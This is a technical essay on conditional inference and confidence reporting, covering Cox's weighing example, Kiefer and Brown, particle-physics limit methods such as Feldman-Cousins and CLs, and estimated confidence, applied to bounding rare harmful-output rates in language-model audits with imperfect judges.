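The best-known argument for conditioning comes from Cox (1958), in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. *Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) retells it with two scales, one that is always right and one that is right half the time. A person uses each scale half the time, so the reported weight is right with probability ¾, but few people would quote that figure for a weight they knew came from the bad scale.

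In Cox's original version, a random device decides whether a single measurement comes from a precise source or a very imprecise one, and the statistician knows which. The statistician tests whether the true mean is zero, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis. A conditional test rejects it when the measurement exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of whichever source produced it. If only the overall 5% error rate matters, a different test has more power. It rejects above about 1.28 standard deviations for the imprecise source and 5 for the precise one, so it wrongly rejects the hypothesis nearly 10% of the time for imprecise measurements and almost never for precise ones. Cox accepts this test if the aim is a rule with certain long-run properties, but considers it "surely no good" for learning from the data in hand.

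The same thing can happen in an audit, as in this example of our own. Suppose an auditor flips a fair coin to choose between checking 300 outputs from a language model and checking 3,000. The auditor could use 95% bounds for both sizes, or 92% bounds for the small audit and 98% bounds for the large one. In the second case, the auditor could still accurately describe the whole procedure as having 95% confidence, because the two sizes are equally likely and the two levels average 95%.

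| Bound after a clean audit | 300 outputs | 3,000 outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for both sizes | 0.994% | 0.100% | 0.55% |
| 92% for small, 98% for large | 0.838% | 0.130% | 0.48% |

The mixed procedure gives smaller upper bounds on average, because lowering the confidence level for small audits reduces their bounds by much more than raising it for large audits increases theirs. An auditor who wanted the smallest possible average would move the two confidence levels further apart, to about 90.9% for small audits and 99.1% for large ones, which is close to the split in Cox's most powerful test.

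This understates the error rate for readers of a small audit. If the true rate is just above 0.838%, 8% of the small audits are clean and give a bound that is too low, yet the auditor reports an error rate of 5% for each. The 5% comes from averaging the 8% with the 2% allowed for a larger audit that nobody carried out. Conditioning on the sample size removes the problem. The auditor can either label the bounds 92% and 98%, or compute a 95% bound for whichever size the coin selected. Auditors who put their actual n into the exact formula already do the latter.

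By Sandved's measure, separate labels of 92% and 98% seem to make little difference. If those were the exact coverage rates, the labels would reduce the expected squared error by 0.0009 compared with a constant 95%. But they are only the minimum coverage for each audit size, so the separate labels can also increase the error. At a true rate of 0.05%, for example, every bound is correct, and the squared error is 0.0034 with the separate labels and 0.0025 with a constant 95%. The better reason for conditioning here is that the reader of a small audit learns the error rate of small audits.

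*Mixtures of Experiments*, a section of Lehmann and Romano's *Conditional Inference* (2022), considers when this reason applies. If a fair coin toss decides between an experiment with power 0.3 and one with power 0.9, the power before the toss is 0.6. Lehmann and Romano say that whether the power should drop to 0.3 once the weaker experiment is selected depends on the context. A manufacturer who repeats the procedure many times may care mainly about the average. If each repetition serves a different client, the client's own experiment matters more. By that standard, a company could judge its auditing programme by the average, but a customer who receives one small audit needs the figure for small audits.

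### What an audit can condition on

Cox advises comparing the data with results that match them in every feature that gives no information about the true value. The outcome of the coin toss is one such feature, because its probabilities are the same for safe and dangerous models. Audits have several others.

The sample size doesn't depend on the rate of harmful outputs when something unrelated to the outputs determines it, such as the budget or the number of users in the week of the audit. The auditor can then condition on the sample size without knowing the probabilities of the different sizes. Lehmann and Romano extend the argument to features whose distribution is unknown, as long as that distribution is unrelated to the quantity of interest. If the auditor stops at the first harmful output, the sample size does depend on the rate, because audits of more dangerous models tend to end sooner.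 It also depends on the rate if the auditor discards outputs that take too long to generate and those outputs are harmful more often than the rest.

The number of cases in each stratum, or subgroup of the population, can also be ancillary. Suppose 10% of a model's traffic is medical questions and an auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random. The auditor expects 300 medical conversations but gets 270, all harmless. The 95% upper bound on the harmful rate in medical conversations is based on the 270 cases checked, which gives 1.10%; 300 harmless cases would have given 0.99%. For the overall harmful rate, the stratum sizes are ancillary only if the auditor already knows each stratum's share of the traffic. Otherwise they contain information about those shares, and so about the overall rate.

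If the auditor assigns judges at random, the judge's identity is ancillary as well. Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity*, present Cox's example as a random choice between two workers doing the same task, and note that conditioning matters most when their work differs greatly in quality. Suppose one judge recognises every harmful output, another misses half of them, and neither raises false alarms. One of them, chosen by coin toss, checks 3,000 outputs. If the auditor reports an upper bound of 0.159% after a clean audit by either judge, we calculate that the error rate is 5% when the true rate is just above that bound. This 5% is the average of about 0.8% for the better judge and 9.2% for the worse one. Conditioning on the judge gives a 95% upper bound of 0.100% for the better judge and 0.200% for the worse one.

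Not every ancillary feature is a good one to condition on. When an auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from a log of a million, the identity of the selected conversations is ancillary, because the auditor knows the probability of every possible selection. If the auditor conditioned on it, the audit would provide information about only those 3,000 conversations and not the rest of the log. Lehmann and Scholz observe that this would largely defeat the purpose of random sampling.

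Sometimes there are also several ancillary statistics and no rule for choosing between them. Lehmann and Romano describe pairs of measurements in which each measurement has a known distribution but the correlation is unknown. The set of first measurements is ancillary, and so is the set of second measurements, but the two sets together are not, so the statistician can condition on either set. Donald Rubin recalls in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* that Neyman told him it was essentially impossible to define this kind of conditioning correctly. Berger, who favours conditioning, agrees that good conditioning statistics are very hard to find in general, and says the frequentist theory remains underdeveloped as a result.

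These difficulties matter less in audits than in statistics generally, because the sample size, the strata and the judge are parts of the audit's design. An auditor can list them in advance without a theory of how to find ancillary statistics.

### Why conditioning on the count fails

The count is still random after the auditor has conditioned on the sample size, the strata and the judge, so conditioning on these features doesn't tell readers how far to trust the bound after a clean audit, when the count is zero. To answer that with an ancillary statistic, the auditor would need a feature of the outcomes whose probability is the same at every rate.

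Lehmann and Scholz prove that no useful feature of this kind exists. The proof applies to any feature of an audit of n cases, such as "the count is even" or "the first harmful case comes before the hundredth". As the true rate approaches zero, a clean audit becomes almost certain. A clean audit either has the feature or lacks it, so the feature's probability approaches 1 or 0. If that probability is the same at every rate, it must be exactly 1 or 0, so the feature is always present or always absent and cannot divide the results into groups. The proof also covers audits that stop at the first harmful output or after 3,000 harmless ones.

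The auditor can condition on the count, but the resulting confidence depends on the true rate. Among audits that find no events, coverage is either 1 or 0, so the guaranteed conditional confidence is zero.

Broader groups of counts do not help. Suppose an auditor puts counts of 0, 1 and 2 in one group and all higher counts in another. At any rate above 0.210%, which is the bound for a count of 2, every bound in the lower group is wrong, so its guaranteed confidence is still zero. The same is true of any group that leaves out the highest possible count, n, because some rate exceeds all of that group's bounds. Only one group can contain n, so dividing the counts into two or more groups always leaves at least one group with no guarantee.

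One response is to condition fully on the observed data. Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962 that two widely accepted principles, one of which is to disregard experiments that nobody performed, together imply the likelihood principle. Under this principle, all the evidence about the rate is in the probability of the observed data at each possible rate, which for a clean audit is (1 − p)^n. Coverage then no longer measures evidence, because it depends on counts that did not occur. Berger and Wolpert accept this conclusion and recommend Bayesian methods. Kiefer conditioned only in part, and so kept a long-run guarantee.

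### Brown's criticisms

Kiefer's theory does not determine which division to use. Kiefer calls one procedure at least as good as another if, whatever the truth and for every level t, the first is at least as likely as the second to reach a correct conclusion with a stated confidence above t. The standard also includes a condition on reports of zero confidence. Brown gives an example of an easy choice that this standard does not settle.

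Two measurements fall at random within half a unit of an unknown value, and a statistician reports an interval around their midpoint that is at most half a unit long. The unconditional confidence is 75%. But the interval's chance of containing the value depends on the distance between the measurements, which is ancillary. If they are half a unit or more apart, the interval is certain to contain the value. If they coincide, the conditional confidence is only 50%. Brown thinks most careful practitioners would condition on the distance. Yet the chance that the interval is right and the stated confidence is above 60% is 75% for the unconditional report and 58% for the conditional one. For a stated confidence above 80%, the chance is 0 for the unconditional report and 37.5% for the conditional one. Neither report is better at every level, so neither is preferable by Kiefer's standard.

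Brown's solution is to ask how useful each level of confidence is to the report's recipient. If usefulness rises faster and faster as confidence increases, so that going from 90% to 100% is worth more than going from 50% to 60%, then conditioning on the distance is better than any other division. Otherwise, another division may be better. For example, suppose a regulator accepts all reports with at least 75% confidence and rejects the rest. By our calculation, the regulator would accept every unconditional report but only 44% of the conditional ones. A developer might well prefer the unconditional report for this reason, but it seems a poor reason to choose it for a safety audit, because the higher acceptance rate comes from approving weak results on the basis of better ones.

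Bayesian critics disliked this freedom to choose. Kiefer (1977), in *The Foundations of Statistics Are There Any?*, quotes one who thought it "lame, lame, lame" to tell experimenters that their confidence should depend on the procedure they had used. Kiefer replied that it was just as lame for a scientist to announce a conclusion and a degree of belief that both depended on a subjective prior. He considered some arbitrariness inescapable in most statistical problems.

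Brown's other criticism is that guaranteeing confidence separately for each group of samples lowers the average guarantee. When conditional coverage depends on the unknown value, the auditor can guarantee only its minimum for each group. The true value is rarely the worst case for every group at once, so the guaranteed levels tend to average less than the actual coverage. Brown calculates the loss for the usual 90% *t* interval with two observations. If the statistician separates samples whose mean is less than one standard deviation from zero from the rest, the guaranteed levels are 93.3% and 80%. Their average is between 80% and 86.7%, depending on the true value, whereas the interval guarantees 90% without the split. Brown concludes that guaranteed conditional statements are not worth making if each extra point of confidence is equally valuable.

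Using an ancillary feature does not lower the average guaranteed level when the coverage in each group is the same for every true value. In the plus-or-minus-1 example, 100% and 50% still average 75%. The minimum levels of 92% and 98% in the coin-toss audit also average the full 95%. Dividing the results by count lowers the average much more. Suppose an auditor of 3,000 outputs reports one guaranteed level for clean audits and another for all the rest. We calculate that these levels are zero for clean audits and 95% for the rest. If the true rate is 0.05%, 22% of audits are clean and the average guaranteed level is 74%. The average is lower for safer models, falling to 25% at a true rate of 0.01%.

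## What should be reported when some flagged events are false alarms?

The bounds so far assume that every event the auditor counts is real. But judges make mistakes, and when harmful outputs are rare, most of the outputs a judge flags may be harmless. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 will raise about four false alarms in an audit of 4,000 outputs, even if the model never produces anything harmful. Particle physicists have the same problem, because a detector built to find a rare particle also records ordinary events that look like it. They call these events background, and most of the methods below come from their work.

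Let m be the expected number of harmful outputs the judge flags, and b the expected number of false alarms. If flags occur independently and each output has a small chance of being flagged, the number of flags x follows a Poisson distribution with mean m + b. For now, suppose the auditor knows b from earlier tests of the judge and wants an upper bound on m.

### Subtracting the expected false alarms

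A simple way to bound m is to compute the ordinary 95% upper bound on m + b and subtract b. The result is at or above m whenever the ordinary bound is at or above m + b, so its coverage is at least 95%. But if b is 4 and the judge flags nothing, the upper bound on m is 3.00 − 4 = −1.00, even though m cannot be negative.

This bound is wrong at every true rate, whereas without false alarms the bound from a clean audit is right if the true rate is low enough. A count of zero is therefore a relevant subset, and Paula, the bettor in Buehler's game, would win every time she bet against the bound. She would also profit by betting whenever the judge raises at most one flag, because by our calculation the bounds from those audits are right at most 83% of the time for any value of m. The method reaches its stated confidence level overall only because such low counts are uncommon. Even if the model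 produces nothing harmful, the chance of zero flags is 1.8%.

A negative bound also tempts people to change the method, for example by choosing a different confidence level. In a statistics lecture for physicists, Cowan (2025) describes an experiment with 2.5 expected background events and none observed. The upper limit on the signal is negative at 90% confidence and 0.496 at 95%. At 91.7923% it is 0.0001, which looks like an excellent measurement. But when there is no signal, the average 95% limit from such experiments is 4.44.

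Estimates of the rate have the same weakness. Let d be the judge's detection rate, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and f its false-alarm rate. If p is the true harmful rate, the expected share of flagged outputs is dp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives the usual correction:

corrected rate = (x/n − f) / (d − f)

With d = 80%, f = 0.1% and 130 flags in 4,000 outputs, the corrected rate is 3.9%. With only one flag, it is −0.09%, which is impossible for a true rate. An auditor can replace the negative estimate with zero, but that doesn't show how high the true rate could be.

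### The Feldman-Cousins method

Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, found a way to avoid impossible limits while keeping the coverage guarantee. For each possible m, a statistician chooses a set of counts whose total probability is at least 90%, say. The interval then consists of every m whose set includes the observed count. An ordinary upper bound comes from leaving the lowest counts out of each set. Feldman and Cousins instead rank the counts by the ratio

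R = P(x, given m) / P(x, given the best possible m)

where the best possible m is x − b, or zero if that is negative. They add counts in order of R until the total reaches 90%.

For example, if b is 3 and m is 0.5, a count of zero has a probability of only 3.0%. But its highest probability under any possible value of m is just 5.0%, at m = 0. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.61, high enough for zero to enter the set. Every count therefore yields an interval that contains some possible values of m. The interval starts at zero for low counts and is two-sided for high counts, so the auditor no longer has to choose between the two types in advance.

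However, the limit still depends on the expected background, b, even when no background events occur. If an experiment sees no events, its 90% limit is 2.44 when b is 0, 1.08 when b is 3 and 0.98 when b is 5, so a worse detector gets a better limit from the same observation. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) gives an example in which improving the analysis makes the limit worse. Physicists see two events against an expected background of five, which gives a limit of 1.73. They then find a way to remove nine-tenths of the background without losing any signal. Both events disappear, and the limit rises to 1.94.

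Feldman and Cousins knew about this behaviour. They attribute the discomfort to a natural wish to read the limit as a probability about m given the data, which a confidence limit does not provide. When the count is below the expected background, they advise also publishing what they call the experiment's sensitivity, the average upper limit that such experiments would obtain if there were no signal. (This differs from a judge's detection rate, which is also commonly called sensitivity.) An experiment with two events against an expected background of 3.5 would report a limit of 2.7 and a sensitivity of 4.6.

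### The KARMEN 2 experiment

KARMEN 2 soon tested this advice. The experiment, at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, used 56 tonnes of liquid scintillator to look for muon antineutrinos turning into electron antineutrinos. Another experiment, LSND, had reported signs of this change. Eitel and Zeitnitz (1998) presented the first year of data in *The Search for Neutrino Oscillations numubar->nuebar with KARMEN*. They expected 2.88 background events, from cosmic rays and three other sources, but observed no events. If there is no signal, the chance of observing no events is 5.6%.

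Subtraction would have given a 90% limit of 2.30 − 2.88, or −0.58 events. Eitel and Zeitnitz instead used the Feldman-Cousins method, which gave a limit of 1.07 events. They would have expected 811 events if the change happened as strongly as theory allows, so the limit on its strength was 1.07/811, or 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This ruled out nearly all the values that LSND favoured. They warned that the limit could weaken as they collected more data.

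Giunti (1999), in *A new ordering principle for the classical statistical analysis of Poisson processes*, calculated that KARMEN's sensitivity was 4.4 events, four times the reported limit of 1.07. A Bayesian limit that treats all values of m as equally likely beforehand is 2.3. The reported limit was so low because the expected background events did not appear. Had KARMEN seen two of them, the Feldman-Cousins limit would have been 3.1. If LSND was right, KARMEN should have seen only about 1.0 to 1.5 signal events. The reported limit nearly excludes that range, but the Bayesian limit excludes none of it. Giunti concluded that the data did not support any firm physical claim.

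Eitel's *Latest Results of the KARMEN2 Experiment* reported 11 events by March 2000, against 12.3 expected. The limit on the strength was again 0.0013, although the detector had by then received about 2.5 times as much beam. (*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* says that the data had quadrupled, which is true of the expected background but not of the beam, because the later analysis also accepted more events.) Eitel obtained even this limit only by using the energy, time and position of each event. We calculate that, from the counts alone, the Feldman-Cousins limit would have weakened from 0.0013 to about 0.0023, while the Bayesian limit would have tightened from 0.0028 to 0.0026. The sensitivity, which improved by a factor of about 2.5, better reflected the experiment's progress.

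Something similar happened with EXO-200, a search for a rare form of radioactive decay. It first recorded one event in its main energy window, where 4.1 were expected. After the exposure quadrupled, the published lower limit on the half-life fell from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ years.

### Conditioning on the background

Roe and Woodroofe's *Improved Probability Method for Estimating Signal in the Presence of Background* proposed a different remedy for KARMEN. If a detector records no events, it has recorded no background or signal events. The expected background then no longer matters, and the limit should be the same as for an experiment with no background that recorded no events. The number of background events is an ancillary statistic because its distribution does not depend on m, and when the total count is zero, its value is known to be zero.

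When the count x is above zero, physicists cannot tell which events are background, but they know that at most x of them are. Suppose the mean background b is 3 and one event is observed. If the mean signal m is 2, the total mean is 5 and the chance of one event or fewer is 4.0%. This chance is low partly because the chance of one background event or fewer is only 19.9%, and a low background is not evidence against m = 2. Among experiments with at most one background event, the chance of at most one event in total is 0.040/0.199, or about 20%, so m = 2 is still compatible with the observation.

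Roe and Woodroofe build this into the Feldman-Cousins method by replacing the Poisson probability of each count k with its probability given at most x background events:

q(k) = p(k; m + b) / P(x; b), if k ≤ x

q(k) = [p(0; b) p(k; m) + p(1; b) p(k − 1; m) + … + p(x; b) p(k − x; m)] / P(x; b), if k > x

Here p(k; μ) is the Poisson probability of exactly k events when the mean is μ, and P(x; μ) is the probability of x or fewer. The first line is short because a total of k ≤ x events cannot include more than x background events. The second line sums over the ways to reach a total of k with at most x background events. The resulting limit for KARMEN is 2.42.

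The choice of method matters most at low counts, as these upper ends of 90% intervals for b = 3 show:

| Events counted | Feldman and Cousins | Giunti | Roe and Woodroofe | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.08 | 1.86 | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 2.49 | 2.94 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 4.86 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 13.2 |

Giunti's figures come from changing the reference value of m in the Feldman-Cousins ratio. This change keeps the coverage guarantee but only partly removes the dependence on b.

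### The coverage objection

Mandelkern and Schultz (2000) pointed out in *A Comment on the Roe-Woodroofe Construction of Poisson Confidence Intervals* that Roe-Woodroofe intervals lack ordinary coverage. With b = 3, the 90% intervals contain the true value only about 87% of the time when m is near 0.4. With b = 10, coverage falls as low as 78%.

Kiefer's theory helps explain the shortfall. His conditional levels average to the unconditional coverage because his groups are separate. Roe and Woodroofe use a different comparison set for each count, and an experiment with no background events, for example, belongs to all of them. Because the sets overlap, the conditional levels need not average to 90%.

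Mandelkern and Schultz repair the intervals by keeping the upper limits for low counts and adjusting the other side of the construction until coverage is at least 90% for every value of m. With b = 3, the intervals for zero to five events stay the same, and the interval for six events changes from 0.42–8.40 to 0.16–8.42. They admit that fixing the intervals afterwards is inelegant, but the results have both sensible limits at low counts and ordinary coverage.

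When b is 3 and m is 0.4, we calculate that the intervals miss the true value only for counts of six or more, where they start above it. The upper limits from low counts do not fall below the true value, so an auditor who wants only an upper bound can condition on the background without losing the unconditional guarantee.

Cousins found another problem with the Roe-Woodroofe method when it is applied to measurements on a continuous scale. If the true value cannot be negative, the method rules out zero after every positive reading, even though half of all readings are positive when the true value is zero. Roe and Woodroofe switched to Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior in their later paper, *Setting Confidence Belts*. Those intervals also lack exact coverage. With b = 3, the coverage of intervals stated at 90% ranges from about 86% to 96.6%.

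### The ratio method

Physicists at particle colliders mostly use a simpler, one-sided version of the same idea, called CLs. They calculate

CLs = P(x; m + b) / P(x; b)

and rule out every m for which this ratio is below 5%. Read, in *Presentation of Search Results*, traces the method to a question that Zech asked about counting experiments. Among experiments with at most x background events, how often is the total also at most x? A total of at most x guarantees that the background is at most x, so the answer is the ratio of the two probabilities. Read and others extended it to the search for the Higgs boson, where each candidate event also had a measured mass and other properties.

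If x is zero, the ratio is e^(−(m + b)) / e^(−b), or e^(−m). The background cancels, so the 95% bound is 3.00 for any b. For higher counts, the bound is higher than the one from subtraction, because dividing by a probability below 1 increases the ratio, and fewer values of m fall below the 5% cutoff. The coverage is therefore at least 95%.

The drawback is that coverage is often well above 95%. When m is just above the bound for a count of x, the chance of a wrong bound is 5% multiplied by P(x; b), the chance that background alone would produce x events or fewer. If b is 4, the error rate is 0.5% just above the bound for one event and 3.1% just above the bound for four. The method is therefore most conservative for results that depend on an unusually low background.

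Read accepts that the method is conservative and that no real series of experiments has exactly the error rate that CLs states. He regards CLs as an approximate confidence in the signal alone, which is what physicists want to know about. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* argues that CLs has no consistent interpretation and does not guarantee coverage. CLs does guarantee coverage for an upper bound based on a single count, as the argument above shows. The objection about interpretation is stronger, although in this simple case CLs can be read clearly as either Zech's conditional probability or the Bayesian probability of a value above m under a uniform prior. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics* (2026) still describes CLs as common practice, but notes that it is not strictly a probability. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*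 (2025) adds that the method never rules out m = 0, so it can set limits but cannot show that a signal exists.

Dark matter searches have used a different method, which Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues proposed in *Power-Constrained Limits* (2011). It keeps the ordinary limit but never excludes values that the experiment had little chance of detecting. If the limit falls below a threshold fixed in advance, physicists report the threshold instead. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) endorses this approach. It has the advantage of easily stated coverage, which is 100% below the threshold and the nominal level above it. But it puts a floor under the limit, much like the repairs that Cousins criticised, and the height of the floor is set by convention. For an audit, the ratio method seems preferable because it needs no such choice.

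### An audit with a known false-alarm rate

This example is our own calculation. An auditor draws 4,000 outputs and uses a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so b is 4. The judge detects 80% of harmful outputs, so if the rate of harmful outputs is p, then m = 4,000 × 0.8 × p = 3,200p. Dividing a bound on m by 3,200 therefore gives a bound on p. All the bounds are at the 95% level.

| Flags | Chance if nothing is harmful | Subtraction | Feldman-Cousins | Ratio method | Harmful rate, ratio method |
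|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | −1.00 | 1.57 | 3.00 | 0.094% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 0.74 | 2.08 | 3.53 | 0.110% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 2.30 | 3.11 | 4.18 | 0.131% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 5.15 | 5.76 | 5.89 | 0.184% |

The result with one flag is more dangerous than the result with none, because a bound of 0.74 looks reasonable while a bound of −1.00 is obviously wrong. The 0.74 translates into a bound of 0.023% on the harmful rate. Even with a perfect judge, an auditor would need an audit of about 12,900 outputs with no flags to support that bound. This audit has 4,000 outputs, and its judge misses a fifth of the harmful ones. The ratio method's bound of 0.110% is far more believable.

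The detection rate matters as much as the false alarms. If the judge detected only half of the harmful outputs, every bound in the last column would be 1.6 times as high.

It is also useful to report the sensitivity, which is the average upper limit. For b = 4, Feldman and Cousins give an average 95% limit of 5.86, or a harmful rate of 0.18%. A reader who sees "at most 0.049%", the Feldman-Cousins bound for zero flags, next to "typically 0.18%" can tell that luck produced most of the difference. With the ratio method the gap is smaller, 0.094% against a typical 0.18%, but still worth reporting. Feldman and Cousins also recommend publishing the inputs so that others can redo the calculation. For this audit, the inputs are the number of flags, the expected false alarms, the number of outputs and the detection rate.

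### When the false-alarm rate is an estimate

In practice, an auditor estimates b by running the judge on outputs that people have already found harmless. If it flags 4 of 4,000 such outputs, the best estimate of b for an audit of the same size is 4, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 10.2. If the audit then produces one flag, subtraction gives 3.65 at the low end of that interval and −5.5 at the high end. The ratio method gives 4.08 at the low end and 3.25 at the high end, and with zero flags it gives 3.00 for any b in the interval.

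Treating the estimate as exact reduces coverage. Suppose the auditor tests the judge on only 1,000 harmless outputs and multiplies the number of false alarms by four. We calculate that when b is 4 and m is 3, the 95% bound from subtraction is then right only 87% of the time. The worst errors occur when the judge happens to raise unusually many false alarms in the test, which makes the auditor subtract too much.

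Rolke and López studied this problem in physics, where researchers often estimate the background from a neighbouring region of the data. If the test is τ times as large as the audit, the flags in the audit have mean m + b and the false alarms in the test have mean τb. For each m, they find the value of b that best fits both counts, then compare this fit with the best fit over all values of m and b. They found that Feldman-Cousins intervals fall short of their stated coverage when computed as if the estimated background were exact. The coverage of their own intervals stays close to the stated level, though it is occasionally slightly below.

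They also describe a dilemma that auditors share. A small neighbouring region contains few events, but a larger one may differ from the region of interest. Similarly, an auditor may have plenty of harmless outputs from an old model or a public dataset, but the judge's false-alarm rate on those may differ from its rate on the model under audit. If the assumed false-alarm rate is 0.02 percentage points too high, the corrected harmful rate is about 0.025 points too low, however many outputs the auditor draws.

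The safest bound ignores b and treats every flag as real. With one flag, the bound on m is 4.74 instead of 3.53, which means a harmful rate of at most 0.148% instead of 0.110%. This bound is valid for any false-alarm rate because m can't exceed m + b. It is only a little higher when flags are few, but with dozens of false alarms it becomes too high to be useful.

The detection rate is usually an estimate as well. If the judge catches 80 of 100 outputs known to be harmful, the auditor can split the permitted error, allowing 2.5% for the detection rate and 2.5% for the count. The lower limit on the detection rate is then 70.8%, the bound on m after zero flags is 3.69, and the bound on the harmful rate is 0.130% instead of 0.094%. This bound assumes that the judge detects harmful outputs as easily in the audit as in the test. Rare failures may be unlike any example in the test, and no calculation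 based on the test results can correct for that difference.

### Rechecking every flag

The auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by having people read the flagged outputs. If they can reliably tell which flags are real, the auditor can discard the false alarms, however many there are, and apply the ordinary bound to the confirmed cases. In the audit of 4,000 outputs, with one flag, the bound on m is 3.00 if the flag turns out to be false and 4.74 if it turns out to be real. The ratio method gives 3.53 for an unchecked flag, which is closer to 3.00 because, with four false alarms expected, a single flag is probably one of them.

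In this audit, people would need to read only about four flagged outputs unless the model was often harmful. Rechecking also makes it practical to lower the judge's threshold for flagging. Suppose that doing so raises the judge's detection rate from 80% to 95% and its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%. People then have to read about 40 flagged outputs, but if none is harmful, the bound on the harmful rate falls from 0.094% to 0.079%.

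If the reviewers also make mistakes, the auditor can treat the judge and reviewers as a single detector. Reviewers who wrongly dismiss 10% of the real cases reduce a detection rate of 80% to 72%. Reviewers who wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms reduce b from 4 to 0.2. When nobody can classify a flag with certainty, *Setting Confidence Belts* offers an intermediate method, which weights each event by how much more often its measured features occur in signal than in background. An auditor could use the judge's confidence score to weight flags in the same way.

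Rechecking flagged outputs doesn't find the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The auditor can look for those by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs, but this is a weak check when harm is rare. If people read 300 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful rate among unflagged outputs is 1%, more than ten times the rate the auditor is trying to rule out.

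## What is estimated confidence, and can it improve a rare-event bound?

Kiefer's method gives no guarantee for clean audits, because coverage within any group of low counts depends on the true rate. Estimated confidence does not use groups. The auditor keeps the usual bound or interval but reports a confidence g(x), which varies with the data x, as an estimate of whether it is correct. Kiefer suggested the idea in 1977. Robinson then defined when one such report is better than another, and Berger added a long-run condition in 1988.

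### Scoring a reported confidence

As in Sandved's inequality, let I be 1 if the interval is right and 0 if it is wrong. Statisticians score a report by its expected squared distance from I:

risk of g = E[(g(X) − I)²]

If an interval contains the true value with probability c among some set of results, and the reported confidence is g for all of them, the expected squared error is (g − c)² + c(1 − c). This is lowest when g equals c, so reports closer to the actual coverage have lower expected error. A report is admissible if no other report has a risk that is at least as low for every true value and lower for some.

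The score alone does not prevent overstatement. Berger's condition, the validity constraint, does so on average:

E[g(X)] ≤ P(the interval contains the true value), for every true value

Valid reports therefore satisfy the empirical frequentist principle. A constant 95% is valid whenever coverage is at least 95%.

A figure that varies with the data can easily fail such a check. Berger considers tests of whether a mean is −1 or 1, each based on four observations, in a field where the mean is −1 half the time. Researchers conclude that the mean is 1 whenever the sample average is positive, and about 2.3% of these conclusions are wrong. If they report each p-value as the probability of error, the reported error for these conclusions averages about 0.12%, roughly a twentieth of the true error rate.

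### What was proved for several normal means

Most of the theory concerns several unknown means, each measured once with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The usual 95% confidence set is a sphere centred on the observed point x. Charles Stein showed that with three or more means, moving x towards the origin gives a better estimate on average. A common version multiplies x by 1 − a/|x|², or by zero if that factor is negative. Here |x| is the distance of x from the origin, and the constant a sets the amount of shrinkage.

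Moving the sphere to the new point also raises its coverage above the usual sphere's. Hwang and Casella (1982), in *Minimax Confidence Sets for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, proved this for every true value when there are four or more means and a is suitably chosen, and they later extended the proof to three means. The gain can be large. For ten means and a = 8, we calculate that coverage is 99.96% if all the means are zero.

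This gain does not appear in the usual report, which gives only the guaranteed minimum coverage. That minimum is still 95%, because coverage falls back towards 95% as the true means move away from zero. Casella and Hwang (2012), in *Shrinkage Confidence Procedures*, point out that an experimenter who reports only the minimum appears to have gained nothing, and they call this a shortcoming of frequentist inference.

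Estimated confidence can report some of the gain, because the average report may now exceed 95% without exceeding the coverage. Lu and Berger worked on this problem in 1989. *The estimated loss frequentist approach*, a doctoral thesis that Berger supervised, describes reports for recentred spheres. These reports satisfy the validity constraint, always exceed the guaranteed minimum, and have lower risk than a constant report of that minimum. George and Casella (1994), in *An Empirical Bayes Confidence Report*, derived another report that always exceeds the minimum and has lower risk.

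The usual sphere offers no such room, since its coverage is exactly 95% for every true value. Even so, with five or more means a report of the form

g(x) = 0.95 + ε/(1 + |x|²)

has a lower risk than a constant 95% if ε is a small enough positive number. The reason is that large errors tend to push the observed point away from the origin. A point that lands close to the origin is therefore more likely to have a small error, and its sphere is more likely to contain the truth. But this report is above 95% for every x while the sphere is right exactly 95% of the time, so it breaks the validity constraint.

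Hwang and Brown (1991), in *Estimated Confidence Under the Validity Constraint*, proved that the constant report is admissible among valid reports for the usual confidence set of a linear model, however many dimensions the set has. Without the validity constraint, it is inadmissible in five or more dimensions. Hwang and Brown concluded that the constant report is justified even from the point of view of someone who has seen the data.

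### Wang's paradox

Wang found that whether a constant confidence report is admissible can depend on data that were never collected. Suppose we want to estimate a weighted sum of the unknown means. For any given weights, the same weighted sum of the measurements is a single normal measurement, and the usual interval around it has 95% coverage. If the weights are fixed in advance, always reporting 95% is admissible. If they are random, with a known distribution that satisfies some symmetry conditions, the constant report is inadmissible with six or more means but admissible with four or fewer.

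The weights are ancillary, so by Cox's argument a statistician who has seen them should treat them as fixed. Yet the interval and its coverage are the same whether the weights are fixed or random, and a better report is available only because the weights could have been different. Sandved's inequality cannot resolve this, because the coverage is still 95% after conditioning on the weights. The same paradox arises in regression when the predictors are random.

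The practical gain varied in Wang's simulations, which estimated the better report's risk as a fraction of the constant report's risk, with 10,000 repetitions per case. In the most favourable setting, with eight means, the ratio was 0.70 when the first mean was 1 and 0.998 when it was 100. Two regression examples gave ratios between 0.95 and 0.998. The simulation error is about 0.01, so the highest ratios are indistinguishable from no improvement.

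Wang's better reports all add a positive amount to the exact coverage, so none of them is valid. An auditor who requires validity could not use them. The paradox therefore shows that the squared-error score, used alone, can favor invalid reports.

### Brown's doubts and Casella's double requirement

When Kiefer first raised estimated confidence, Brown wrote in a 1977 comment that the idea was interesting but its development unsatisfactory, because it gave no way to compare procedures by their long-run performance. He suggested penalizing the distance between the estimated and the true conditional confidence, but doubted that such a penalty would fit the practical situations in which people want an estimated confidence. Later work, including his own with Hwang, took a similar approach.

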